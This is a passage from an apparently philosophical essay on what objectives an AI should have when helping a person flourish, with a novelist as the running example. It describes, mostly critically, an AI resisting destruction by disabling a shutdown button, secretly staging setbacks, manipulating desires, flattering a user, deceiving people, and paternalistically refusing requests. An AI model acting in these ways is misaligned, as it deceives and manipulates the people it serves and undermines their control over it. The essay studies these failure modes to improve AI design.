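| Delivered novel | 8, 6, 5, 5, 5 | 29 | 0 | −3 |
| Coaching | 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 26 | 3,000 | +5 |
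| Staged triumph | 4, 3, 4, 6, 10 | 27 | 3,000 | +6 |

When the AI delivers the novel, she is delighted at first but gets used to having it. When it coaches her, the work is hard until her writing improves. In the staged version, the AI arranges for her to have a bad second year and a wonderful fifth.

An AI that maximizes total pleasure will induce the feeling. Looking further ahead wouldn't change this. If every later year were like the fifth, coaching would catch up with the delivered novel after six years, when both would total 34 points. Nothing could catch up with the induced feeling, because it is already at the top of the scale.

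An AI that maximizes skilled hours has no reason to prefer coaching to staging, because she writes for 3,000 hours either way. If it uses pleasure to break the tie, it chooses staging, which scores one point higher. It also chooses staging if its objective is improvement from the first year to the last.

Coaching comes first only if the objective measures what she did herself. If an hour counts only when the AI didn't secretly create the problem she was working on or fix the result, coaching keeps all 3,000 hours and staging loses many of them. A desire-satisfaction view can also favour coaching if she wants to succeed by her own work, but the AI then has to find out the same facts about who did what.

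### Each objective at its limit

A powerful optimizer would search beyond the four options for whatever scored highest, and the result could be alarming. The AI may be doing exactly what the theory recommends, so that anyone who objects to the result has to object to the theory. It may instead be exploiting a gap between the theory and the proxy, which even the theory's defenders can object to.

If the objective were pleasure, the AI could drop the story about a novel and stimulate her brain directly. If it measured pleasure by her reports, it might train her to report tens whatever she felt, which would be a fault of the proxy. But if the stimulation did give her pleasure, hedonism implies that it would be good for her, so the proxy would not be at fault.

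*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) discusses a more extreme case from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. If the right thing to do were whatever produced the most pleasure overall, a superintelligent AI would have strong moral reasons to turn as much matter as it could into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that yields the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so everyone would die. This conclusion requires both hedonism about wellbeing and the moral premise that new pleasure elsewhere can make up for a person's death. Hedonism about wellbeing isn't enough by itself, because hedonium doesn't benefit a dead novelist.

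Bostrom says in Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview, that pleasure might be the most important single thing in a good future, and that people who look down on it might change their minds if they sampled what advanced technology could offer. But technology that powerful could probably make anyone approve of it, so their approval would be weak evidence of pleasure's value.

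An AI that maximized skilled hours would assign the novelist work. In the table she writes for 600 hours a year, or about 12 a week. If she did nothing but write and sleep eight hours a night, she could write for 5,840 hours a year, and dinner with friends would count as lost time. Most of this problem comes from using skilled hours as a proxy for living well. Aristotle thought living well requires friends, and deciding how to spend a day is itself a use of reason, which an assigned timetable would take from her. But he also held that people rest for the sake of activity. A tired novelist might reasonably object to this part of the theory and think a quiet evening is good whether or not it helps her work the next day.

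If the AI's objective were a writer's effort, it could delete her chapters and turn publishers against her, then start again whenever she recovered, much like a system that is rewarded for gains but not penalized for losses. Using a proxy such as signs of strain would be worse, because despair would score highly. The problem also lies partly in the theory, because on Bradford's account even sabotage can make her achievement greater. A defender can still reply that the sabotage does her more harm than good.

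Improvement is even easier to exploit. The AI could keep the novelist at 0 for a year and then switch on the induced feeling, for a gain of 10 where staging managed only 6. Nobody holds that improvement is all that matters, so the proxy is again at fault. Glasgow treats it as a bonus on top of how well each period goes. If pleasure measures how well each year goes, and w is the weight on improvement, then

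score = total pleasure + w × (last year − first year)

Taking a point from the first year lowers the total by 1 and raises the bonus by the weight w, so early deprivation raises the score only if w is above 1. If w is one half, deprivation doesn't help, but the induced feeling scores 50 and staging only 30. Staging would overtake the induced feeling only if w were nearly 4, and early deprivation would then raise the score too. On these figures, no weight rules out both the induced feeling and the deprivation. Glasgow could avoid this problem by counting something besides pleasure in each year.

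Velleman and Kauppinen care more about how events connect, and an AI serving their view might script a person's life. *Varieties of Doom* describes the novella *Friendship Is Optimal*, in which a superintelligent AI creates friends for each person. These friends are full people who exist only as the cast of someone else's story, which seems wrong however well the story goes for its main character. Scoring only how a life story reads would be a bad proxy for Kauppinen's view, because his formula discounts success that a person didn't achieve through her own abilities. But an AI could design a plot in which the novelist truly earns her success, and the formula has no term for who designed the plot.

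If the objective is satisfied desires, changing the desires may be easier than satisfying them. *The Culture novels as a dystopia* suggests that something like this happens in Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novels, where superintelligent machines called Minds take care of a rich society called the Culture. Its citizens have remarkably tame values for such a huge population, and the essay concludes that the Minds must have controlled them, perhaps through propaganda but more probably by genetic means.

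A desire theorist can reply that only desires the novelist would have had without interference should count. That is reasonable, but it is hard to build into an objective because good coaching also changes desires, as when a writer improves and is no longer satisfied with her old sentences. The AI would need a way to tell teaching from manipulation, and a theory that values satisfied desires regardless of their source doesn't provide one. If the AI used what she said she wanted as a proxy for her desires, it could also change what she said and leave the desires themselves unsatisfied.

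### Fun Theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, has tried to describe a future that avoids outcomes like these. In his essays on "Fun Theory" (winter 2008–09), he asks what would make life worth living for people with vastly better technology. He condensed the essays into *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), as advice for anyone imagining a utopia. For example, he says that lives should contain novelty and difficult challenges, and should get better over time without anyone choreographing them.

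In *High Challenge*, machines do all the work and people play computer games. But games take effort too, so programmers write software to help with the hard parts, until nothing is left but a screen that displays "YOU WIN" forever. Yudkowsky concludes that a long-term purpose has to be good to pursue, not just to achieve. In his terms, people should value "4D states", which extend through time, as well as "3D states", which don't.

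One commenter objected that memories are part of the present, so a 3D state that includes them should be worth just as much. But an AI could supply false memories. The novelist could be in the same state of mind after five years of writing or an afternoon of brain surgery, and a process theorist thinks it matters which happened.

Yudkowsky makes an exception for urgent problems. He thinks that if you had spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer and an alien superintelligence offered you one for thirty dollars, you should take it, because even one patient's suffering outweighs the fun of finding it yourself. His theory is about what people should do once no such emergencies remain.

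The demand that life should keep getting better leads to some odd arithmetic. In *Continuous Improvement*, Yudkowsky considers someone whose pleasures have to grow by 10% a year to keep ahead of adaptation. Half joking, he assumes that an orgasm releases a microgram of neurotransmitters, and works out that it could grow about 10⁴⁷ times more intense before the chemicals collapsed into a black hole. That allows

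log(10⁴⁷) ÷ log(1.1) ≈ 1,135 years

A brain that stored pleasure as a number in an ordinary computer format could record values up to about 10³⁰⁸, but even that range would run out in less than 7,500 years.

A second estimate assumes improvement of only 2% a year, and supposes that the value a mind can contain grows with the cube of its size. At 2% a year, value grows tenfold in about 116 years, so the mind itself grows tenfold in three times as long, or about 350 years. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so the growth has to stop after

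80 × 350 = 28,000 years

even if one person gets every atom. This calculation starts from a mind made of a single atom. A human brain already has about 10²⁶ atoms, which leaves 54 tenfold increases and only about 19,000 years. If the mind needed to grow by just a fixed amount each year, the person could live far longer, perhaps until the end of the universe.

Yudkowsky suggests that people may need improvements proportional to what they already have, because they tend to notice differences that way. But failing to notice an improvement doesn't make a life bad. People seem to adapt only partly to many good things, and one commenter thought that ordinary ups and downs would be enough, since memories fade. Bostrom also doubts that every pleasure has to grow. He suggests, in a passage the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in a *Book Review*, that your 162,330th cup of tea, on your 200th birthday,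 may be as good as one you drank a century earlier.

### Shallow and deep redundancy

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) describes a future in which AI development has gone well and human effort no longer serves any practical purpose. Hammerton's review, also called *Deep Utopia* (2024), explains that Bostrom separates two problems. Shallow redundancy is the loss of paid work, and Bostrom's answer is a culture that teaches people to make good use of leisure. Deep redundancy is the loss of practical reasons to do things even for oneself. Nobody needs to exercise if tiny robots can keep them fit while they sleep, or to study if an AI can edit knowledge into their brain. The novelist wouldn't need coaching either, because the AI could make her a better writer overnight.

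In the interview, Bostrom compares practical needs, such as earning the rent, to an insect's exoskeleton, which gives shape to the soft parts inside. He then considers what a life without them could still contain:

- pleasure;
- "experience texture", such as the beauty or truth that a person takes pleasure in;
- artificial purpose, from goals people set themselves with limits on the means, as in golf;
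- purposes that come from other people and from traditions;
- "quiet values", such as honouring one's ancestors, which urgent problems now hide as daylight hides the stars.

An AI could supply the first two by acting on someone's brain. Artificial purpose is close to Suits's account of games, and no AI can play a person's game for her. Purposes that come from other people also require her to act herself. If a couple want their friend's own words at their wedding, a better speech from an AI won't satisfy them, so the friend has a real reason to write their own.

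Alexander finds some of these purposes gimmicky. For example, one person could pledge to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber has someone to save. The wedding speech seems better because the couple already care who writes it, whereas the pledge exists only to give the climber something to do.

Alexander also doubts that sport would survive perfect knowledge. If a computer could predict from your genes and training exactly how much you would lift, a weightlifting contest would have little suspense. But the weight would be just as hard to lift, so this is a stronger objection to sport as entertainment than to the effort view.

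Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher who studies meaning in life, holds that a meaningful life must produce something of value, and deep redundancy would make that impossible. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate what is good. An Aristotelian could partly agree, since thinking is an activity that needs no further result. Someone who holds the effort view would see less value in a life of appreciation.

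Hammerton mainly objects that Bostrom never says how to weigh the goods against each other. Bostrom suggests that wonderful experiences might make up for a loss of meaning, but without weights nobody can tell whether they do. An AI designer would have to set those weights, because an objective function that combines several goods has to give each of them some weight.

Other critics question the problem itself. The Bayesian Investor blog's review, *Deep Utopia* (2024), points out that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and finds this a stronger argument than Bostrom's main ones. It adds that someone who lived for millions of years would probably come to feel differently about purpose. Chace doubts that the world would ever run out of problems, because every solution so far has revealed new ones. But new problems give people a purpose only if an AI can't solve them first.

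### A helper who could always step in

In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky complains that the people of the Culture need to be useful, but the Minds don't need them. They do good works in less advanced societies, but a Mind could do the same work faster and better. He compares them to the children in C. S. Lewis's Narnia, who help the lion Aslan win a war that Aslan could have won alone. He thinks giving people minor roles to "supply meaning" doesn't solve this. One commenter replied that the Culture's people do need the Minds, to protect them from would-be tyrants. That may justify having the Minds, but it doesn't give the people anything to do.

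A helper can also make someone's work matter less without doing much of it. In an example from *Free to Optimize*, an AI wants you to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750, so it gives you $250 and leaves. On one view, you made 99.975% of the money yourself, but on another, your work made no difference, because the AI would have given you the whole million if it had expected you to do nothing. The table compares this AI with two that give a fixed sum.

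| What the AI does | Your total if you work | Your total if you don't | Difference your work makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes up whatever you will lack | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Gives $250 regardless | $1,000,000 | $250 | $999,750 |
| Gives $1,000,000 regardless | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |

Your work matters as much under the most generous AI as under the one that gives only $250. Yudkowsky worries that the value of help then depends on how the AI reached its decision, since two AIs could give the same $250 for different reasons. A commenter suggested the simpler test of asking what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less. This seems right and is enough for the table.

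The same test applies to the novelist. Suppose the AI would have rewritten her book if it were bad, but she writes a good one and the AI never touches it. Readers would have had a good book either way. But only she could write a good book of her own, because if the AI had rewritten it, she would have had a different achievement or none. She therefore loses little from the AI's readiness to help if she wanted to write well, but much more if she wanted readers to have something they couldn't have had without her.

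Protecting people from harm is different from guaranteeing that they succeed. A climber with a rescue team can still fail to reach the summit, and the possibility of failing seems enough to make most challenges real. For people who want more danger, Bostrom briefly suggests zones without utopia's protections. Alexander asks what should happen when someone falls into a crevasse there and shouts that he has changed his mind. A safe word would restore the protection, but without one he would die for a more authentic climb.

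Knowing that help is available can still spoil an activity. *Harmful Options* (2008) imagines a computer game with an always-visible corridor that leads past every enemy to the goal. Yudkowsky thinks the corridor would make the game less fun even for a player who never took it. One commenter felt a similar temptation in Skyrim, where players can lower the difficulty at any time, while another enjoyed turning down clearly bad options. Climbers also seem able to enjoy a mountain that a helicopter could take them up, so the effect probably varies with the person and the activity.

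An AI could avoid the problem by hiding its help. The novelist would then feel the full pressure to try and would enjoy her triumph as long as she never found out. Yudkowsky objects that people want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do. He makes the same point about a race, which is a real contest only if nobody has chosen the winner in advance.

How much the secrecy takes away depends on what the AI hides. If it secretly caused only the setbacks, she really overcame them, though she never agreed to them. If it secretly made sure she would succeed, her 3,000 hours of writing were real, but she didn't succeed against the odds, because she couldn't have failed. In both cases she is wrong about what happened, and in the second she may overestimate her ability and stake her next five years on it. Even a hedonist should worry about that, unless the AI plans to keep staging her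 life.

Yudkowsky suggests helping people through better rules that are stable and the same for everyone. People know that gravity doesn't adapt to them, so they learn to use it instead of praying to it to spare an aeroplane. A commenter replied that rules good enough to improve the world might have to be so complicated that people would in effect be living under an alien mind. A powerful enough AI might also foresee how the novelist's life would go under each set of rules, and if it chose the rules to bring about a particular ending for her, it would still be staging her life.

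## Proposals for AI objectives that protect human activity

Designers could reward an AI for how much a person can do for herself, which researchers call empowerment. This goal is less ambitious than maximizing her wellbeing, and it does not require a theory of the good life or a guess about what she wants. To have an AI maximize wellbeing, designers must choose a theory of wellbeing, and a powerful optimizer can take any such theory to an alarming extreme.

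### Rewarding a person's influence

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined empowerment in terms of information. Someone has a lot of it if her actions make a large difference to what happens later:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here A is her action, S is the state of the world some time later, and H is uncertainty, measured in bits. (A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty.) The formula gives how much knowing her action reduces uncertainty about that later state. Her empowerment is the largest possible reduction over all the ways she might choose her actions.

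Suppose the novelist can send her publisher a happy ending or a sad one. If the publisher prints whichever she sends, she has 1 bit of empowerment. If the publisher always prints the happy one, she has none. If a faulty computer swaps the endings one time in ten, she has about 0.53 bits. An AI rewarded for her empowerment would therefore fix the computer, and it could do so without knowing which ending she preferred.

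Du, Tiomkin and colleagues proposed empowerment in *AvE* (2020) as a way to assist people whose goals are hard to infer, and tried a simplified version with people doing a simulated remote-control task. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers, Ellis and colleagues made the idea practical in more complicated settings by measuring the influence of a person's actual actions, which they call effective empowerment. They tested it with simulated partners in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. In a cramped kitchen, the partner scored 91 with their assistant and 69 with one that acted at random. In another kitchen, their assistant learned to wait until its partner put an onion in a pot and then add one to the same pot, even though a different pot was nearly full.

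When empowerment is measured from actual behaviour, the novelist who always chooses sad endings has an effective empowerment of zero, because anyone could have predicted her choice and knowing it reduces no uncertainty. The original definition still gives her a full bit, because it counts the happy ending she could write but never will, and neither measure covers whether she is writing well.

### A coding assistant that stops early

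Programmers often accept a large block of code from an AI and then have to repair the part that rests on a wrong assumption. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) used empowerment to train an assistant to stop sooner. They reasoned that someone writing predictable code has little influence over what comes next, so the assistant should write that code and leave the next real decision to the programmer.

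To train it, they cut an existing program at a random point and used a language model to estimate how likely each continuation was. The assistant then learned to supply the longest continuation whose overall probability stayed above a threshold. Suppose the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.3, and the threshold is 0.8. The running product is 0.95, then 0.90, 0.86 and 0.26, so the assistant learns to write three pieces and stop.

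Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained version limited to short suggestions, without knowing which was which, and 78% expected to enjoy using the trained one more. The trained assistant made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person versus 333), and people accepted a larger share of them (8.1% versus 6.2%) and deleted less of what they accepted. In simulations where another language model acted as the programmer, the method raised the share of problems solved. But the human study measured what people liked and kept, so it doesn't show that they wrote better programs or learned more.

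The method protects a person's decisions only as long as the AI can't predict them. With the threshold fixed, a better predictor would write longer continuations. An AI that could predict the novelist's book word for word would leave her nothing to decide and write all of it, much like Nozick's result machine. The AI would also take over predictable work that can be good practice, as a beginner's first hundred loops presumably are.

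### Counting the goals within reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure influence by the goals a person could achieve. With the settings they recommend,

power = log₂ (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

where each p is her probability of reaching one possible goal if she tried. Squaring favours reliability. Two goals she can certainly reach give her 1 bit, while four goals with a probability of one half give her 0.

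Suppose the novelist might want any of three books to exist. (The probabilities are invented.)

| What the AI does | Novel | Memoir | Play | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Coaches her | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.99 bits |
| Writes any book she asks for | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.58 bits |

The AI ghostwriter scores highest because the measure counts whatever the writer can bring about, with or without the AI. A designer could change the goals so that only books the writer wrote herself count, much as a reward function can record who wrote each chapter. Heitzig and Potham suggest another remedy for dependence: make the AI assume that it might at any time start acting randomly or even against people's power. The AI would then have a reason to teach the writer to write without it.

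In their only experiment, a simulated robot shared a small grid with a simulated person behind a locked door. The robot did not know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way. It is encouraging that the robot learned to move aside, but a grid with one door is far simpler than a human life.

The method also limits trade-offs between people. The AI scores each person as −2^(−power) and adds up the scores. Two people with 1 bit of power each score −½ − ½ = −1. If one of them loses her bit, her score alone falls to −1. The other person's score is always below zero, so the total will be lower than before, however much power he gains.

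Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a similar measure from axioms and work out how an AI using it would behave in simple cases. It would offer a limited number of options, because people choose badly from very long menus. If someone's commands were wrong one time in ten, it would typically ask her to confirm a command once before obeying. It would usually let people pause it but disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose the power its help gave them. It might also mislead people about one another if false beliefs helped them reach their goals. Heitzig and Potham hesitate to call such effects undesirable, since they occur only when total human power goes up, though a person who wanted to get rid of the AI would surely disagree.

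Other people can also lose influence when an AI empowers only its user. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant in small grids with walls and movable boxes. In 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do, an assistant trained to empower the user left the bystander with less influence than a randomly acting assistant did. Sometimes it blocked the bystander's way, and sometimes it never moved a box that trapped the bystander in a corner. An assistant that inferred the user's goal was worse for the bystander, whose influence it reduced in 96% of layouts when it could also freeze them. Rewarding the assistant for both people's empowerment often helped the bystander, but the user then achieved less.

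### Having options and using them

Aristotle thought having a virtue was not enough for living well, since a person could have one while asleep, when it did no good. Empowerment, as originally defined, has the same limitation as a measure of living well, because a woman who could write any of a hundred books scores very highly even if she writes none.

Using an option can even lower the score. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have a child and can then go on fewer kinds of holiday. Few people would want an AI to discourage them from having children for that reason. Someone who spends three years writing a novel also gives up other things she might have done. An AI that aimed to keep as many of her options open as possible could repeatedly suggest that she wait before committing to anything.

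A defender can reply that the AI's job is to provide opportunities and the person's is to act on them, which is attractive because it keeps her in charge. It works better to limit which opportunities an AI may take away than to have it maximize them, because a limit gives the AI no reason to discourage a commitment she makes freely.

### Promoting mathematics mathematically

In the essay published by The Gradient, Grietzer wants AI systems to reason the way people do within a practice, such as mathematics, friendship or art. A practice includes actions, the skills and resources they require, and standards for judging them. Grietzer's slogan is "promote x x-ingly". For example, a mathematician promotes mathematics by doing excellent mathematics, and someone who cares about kindness tries to spread it by kind means.

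The main example comes from Terence Tao's account of good mathematics. Tao holds that the best work is part of a larger story, building on earlier achievements and leading to later ones. He also observes that mathematics that is good in one way, such as having an elegant proof, tends to lead to mathematics that is good in other ways. He tentatively concludes that a single quality may underlie all these ways of being good.

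If the whole and its parts keep producing one another, Grietzer takes that as evidence that the whole is worth caring about for its own sake. Someone used to separating means from ends might instead conclude that the larger story matters only because it produces good proofs and theorems.

The causal facts can't settle this, because we would expect them on either reading. Something can also sustain itself without being good, as when a skilfully conducted feud leads to more feuding. Grietzer can exclude feuds by requiring that excellence in a practice go together with more specific qualities that already seem valuable, such as clear explanation in mathematics. But then at least part of the practice's value may come from those qualities, and the loop may only explain why the practice lasts.

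Whether the slogan works depends partly on the loop between present and later excellence. Grietzer's "material efficacy condition" requires that, in ordinary circumstances, the most excellent action within a practice is also roughly the best action within it for producing more excellence later. There are exceptions. If a billionaire offered mathematics $100 billion on condition that a leading mathematician did some long division by hand, the long division would do more for mathematics than any theorem.

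The condition may also stop holding. Bessis argues that AI can prove hard theorems without producing new concepts. If so, an AI told to promote mathematics mathematically could keep producing proofs that don't help anyone do better mathematics, unless its designers had a good way to judge excellence.

### A choice with numbers

For qualities such as honesty and kindness, which apply to every kind of activity, Grietzer proposes a score with two parts:

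score = f(quality of this action) + g(expected total quality of later actions)

Both parts have an upper limit, and the limit on g is lower. Suppose an AI values honesty and has just read a dull chapter by the novelist. It can criticize the chapter bluntly, in which case she may stop using it, criticize it more gently and leave out a minor fault, or flatter her, so that she stays for years and receives much honest advice later. Let f be the honesty of the present remark, from 0 to 10, and let g be 3F/(F + 100), where F is the total honesty expected later. The value of g stays below 3 however large F becomes.

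| Response | Honesty now | Honesty later (F) | Plain sum | Two-part score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt criticism | 9 | 25 | 34 | 9 + 0.60 = 9.60 |
| Gentler criticism | 8 | 300 | 308 | 8 + 2.25 = 10.25 |
| Flattery | 1 | 900 | 901 | 1 + 2.70 = 3.70 |

An AI that maximized the plain sum would flatter her if that led to more honesty later. The two-part score rules this out because flattery can never reach 4, however much honesty it makes possible later. A simple penalty for each lie would not rule it out. Under the two-part score, the AI would still give up a little honesty now for much more later, so the rule is not an absolute ban on lying. Somebody has to choose the limits on how much honesty it can give up.

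Nobody has shown that training would reliably produce such an AI. One condition Grietzer suggests for it to work is that excellent actions must bring in enough resources to support more such actions. For example, a young actor could become president of the United States and then have her pick of directors, or she could start in a regional theatre, where acting well would earn her better directors and parts. If starting in the theatre worked much worse than becoming president first, training would tend to favour seeking power over acting well.

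### Where a practice ends

A mathematician who picks up a pen to write a proof is arguably doing mathematics. It is less clear whether she still is when she takes the bus to her office or buys amphetamines to help her concentrate. The same question arises for an AI mathematician, about actions ranging from searching for papers to turning the Earth into computers. Grietzer thinks practices have natural boundaries that would exclude turning the Earth into computers, but admits that the boundaries are hard to draw.

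Grietzer proposes treating gathering resources, coaching and therapy as "support practices" with standards of their own. A good couples' therapist, for example, helps a relationship without taking part in it. A good writing coach would similarly help the novelist write her book without becoming its author. But an AI therapist on Mars might care for a couple there very well and still take the Earth's resources to become a better therapist for them. Grietzer therefore adds that an AI should do everything carefully, kindly and honestly. The AI's safety would then depend mostly on these general virtues, and designers would need a reliable way to rate kindness in new situations.

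A sophisticated maximizer could also adopt Grietzer's rule. If fraud and bribery usually damage science, someone who wants as much scientific truth as possible has good reason to stick to honest research. Grietzer replies that a quantity such as total philosophical excellence makes sense only within a practice. A maximizer who valued it would have to ask whether to fill the universe with copies of ancient Greek philosophy, and Grietzer thinks such questions have only arbitrary answers.

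That reply works against someone who wants to maximize excellence across the whole universe, but a maximizer could use a more limited total. In practice, the maximizer has a reason to drop the rule as soon as fraud would produce more truth, whereas an AI with the two-part score gives up the extra truth. Grietzer counts that loss as an advantage, because an AI that has found a dishonest way to produce enormous amounts of truth has probably misunderstood something. The two-part score is still a quantity to maximize, but it gives more weight to the quality of the present action.

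### Letting users choose

Other proposals try to let people decide for themselves what a good life is. Laukkonen and colleagues propose "positive alignment", in which AI actively supports flourishing as well as avoiding harm, but in ways that users decide for themselves. They distinguish consented guidance, in which a user authorizes an AI to help her align her immediate actions with her deeper goals, from a system that sets those goals for her. They also hold that someone who wants an AI that simply follows instructions should be able to have one.

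This requires the AI to find out what a person's deeper goals are. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the two usual methods, studying a person's choices and giving the AI written principles, aren't good at this. Choices don't show whether someone values what she does or does it out of habit, social pressure or addiction. Written principles are too vague. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an AI told to be helpful could justify supplying them, refusing, or explaining the ideas without giving the answers.

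Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which record why something matters to a person and how it relates to their other values. One existing method interviews people about what they pay attention to when they make a meaningful choice. A novelist asked about a good day's writing might mention sentences that surprised her, and an AI that had this record would have a reason not to write those sentences for her. Their proposal, full-stack alignment, would also apply such models to companies, markets and governments, so that a company, for example, doesn't reduce people's wish for friendship to a target for daily users. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical.

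Thick models also aren't neutral. The interview method counts a criterion as a value only if it isn't merely a means to something else, so wanting to make money doesn't qualify. This helps an AI look past passing wants. But a woman who writes thrillers to pay her rent may have good reason to want the next one finished by Friday, and an AI that kept asking what writing meant to her would annoy her.

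What people value also changes, partly because of the AI they use. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) includes a person's beliefs and several layers of her preferences, from momentary wants to her sense of who she is, in the state that an AI affects. The AI tries to improve her wellbeing within limits on how it may change her. One limit is on the total conflict between the layers over time, and another is on how much she later regrets the outcome.

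Suppose the novelist wants each chapter finished tonight but also thinks of herself as a writer. If an AI writes a chapter for her every night, the two layers conflict by 3 points a night, or 90 points over 30 nights. Coaching frustrates only her impatience, for 1 point a night, or 30 in total. A limit of 50 therefore allows the AI to coach her but not to write for her, which looks right. However, the limit also allows the AI to write for her while talking her out of wanting to be a writer. If this took ten nights, the conflict would stop at 30 points, and afterwards she might have no regrets.

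Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation, and this example suggests that their proposal depends heavily on those limits. A stricter test would allow only actions that are at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences she might have. Kanwal and Tran object that such a test would often require the AI to do nothing, since almost any useful help changes what people want. Their own proposal is a sketch, and it relies on inner states that an AI can only infer.

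### The charge of paternalism

An AI that protects human effort may have to refuse requests. If a novelist asks for a finished chapter and gets three questions about her main character, she can reasonably complain that the AI has decided what is good for her. Even if the process view is true, it doesn't follow that anyone may enforce it. The players in Suits's games also accept their obstacles voluntarily, so writing is less plausibly a good for someone who does it only because a machine won't help.

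An AI that gives hints instead of finished work mainly burdens people who only want the result. Someone writing to her landlord about a broken boiler usually just wants it fixed, and would rather spend the hour with her children or on her own novel than on improving the letter. If nine in ten people who ask for such a letter want only the letter, giving everyone hints would waste the time of nine people to protect the practice of one. That person could have asked for coaching.

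The case for withholding answers is much stronger when the person has asked the AI to withhold them. The novelist could tell the AI in the morning not to write any of her book, even if she begs it to at midnight. Refusing her at midnight follows a decision she made herself, which is what Laukkonen and colleagues mean by consented guidance. But she may have learned something since the morning, for instance that her deadline has moved. A setting she could change with a day's notice would protect her from a passing impulse without binding her to a plan she no longer accepts.

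A school has a further reason to restrict AI help, because its pupils are children and it has a duty to teach them. The experiments in which pupils learned less with an ordinary chatbot support using a hint-giving AI tutor in class, but they don't justify making adults use one at home. A hospital that requires doctors to practise without AI may not be acting paternalistically, because the practice protects patients.

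An AI that always supplies the result isn't neutral either. As Kanwal and Tran argue, any design makes some actions easier and so affects what people come to want. An assistant that offers to write the next paragraph whenever the novelist pauses is influencing her too, even though it never refuses her requests. A designer could avoid both problems by having the AI ask once, at the start of a project, whether she wants the work done for her or wants help doing it, and remember her answer.

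A mathematician's own AI settings can't stop someone else from using AI to solve the same open problem. To keep some problems for people, mathematicians and AI companies would have to agree not to use AI on them, and anyone who needed the answers would have to wait.
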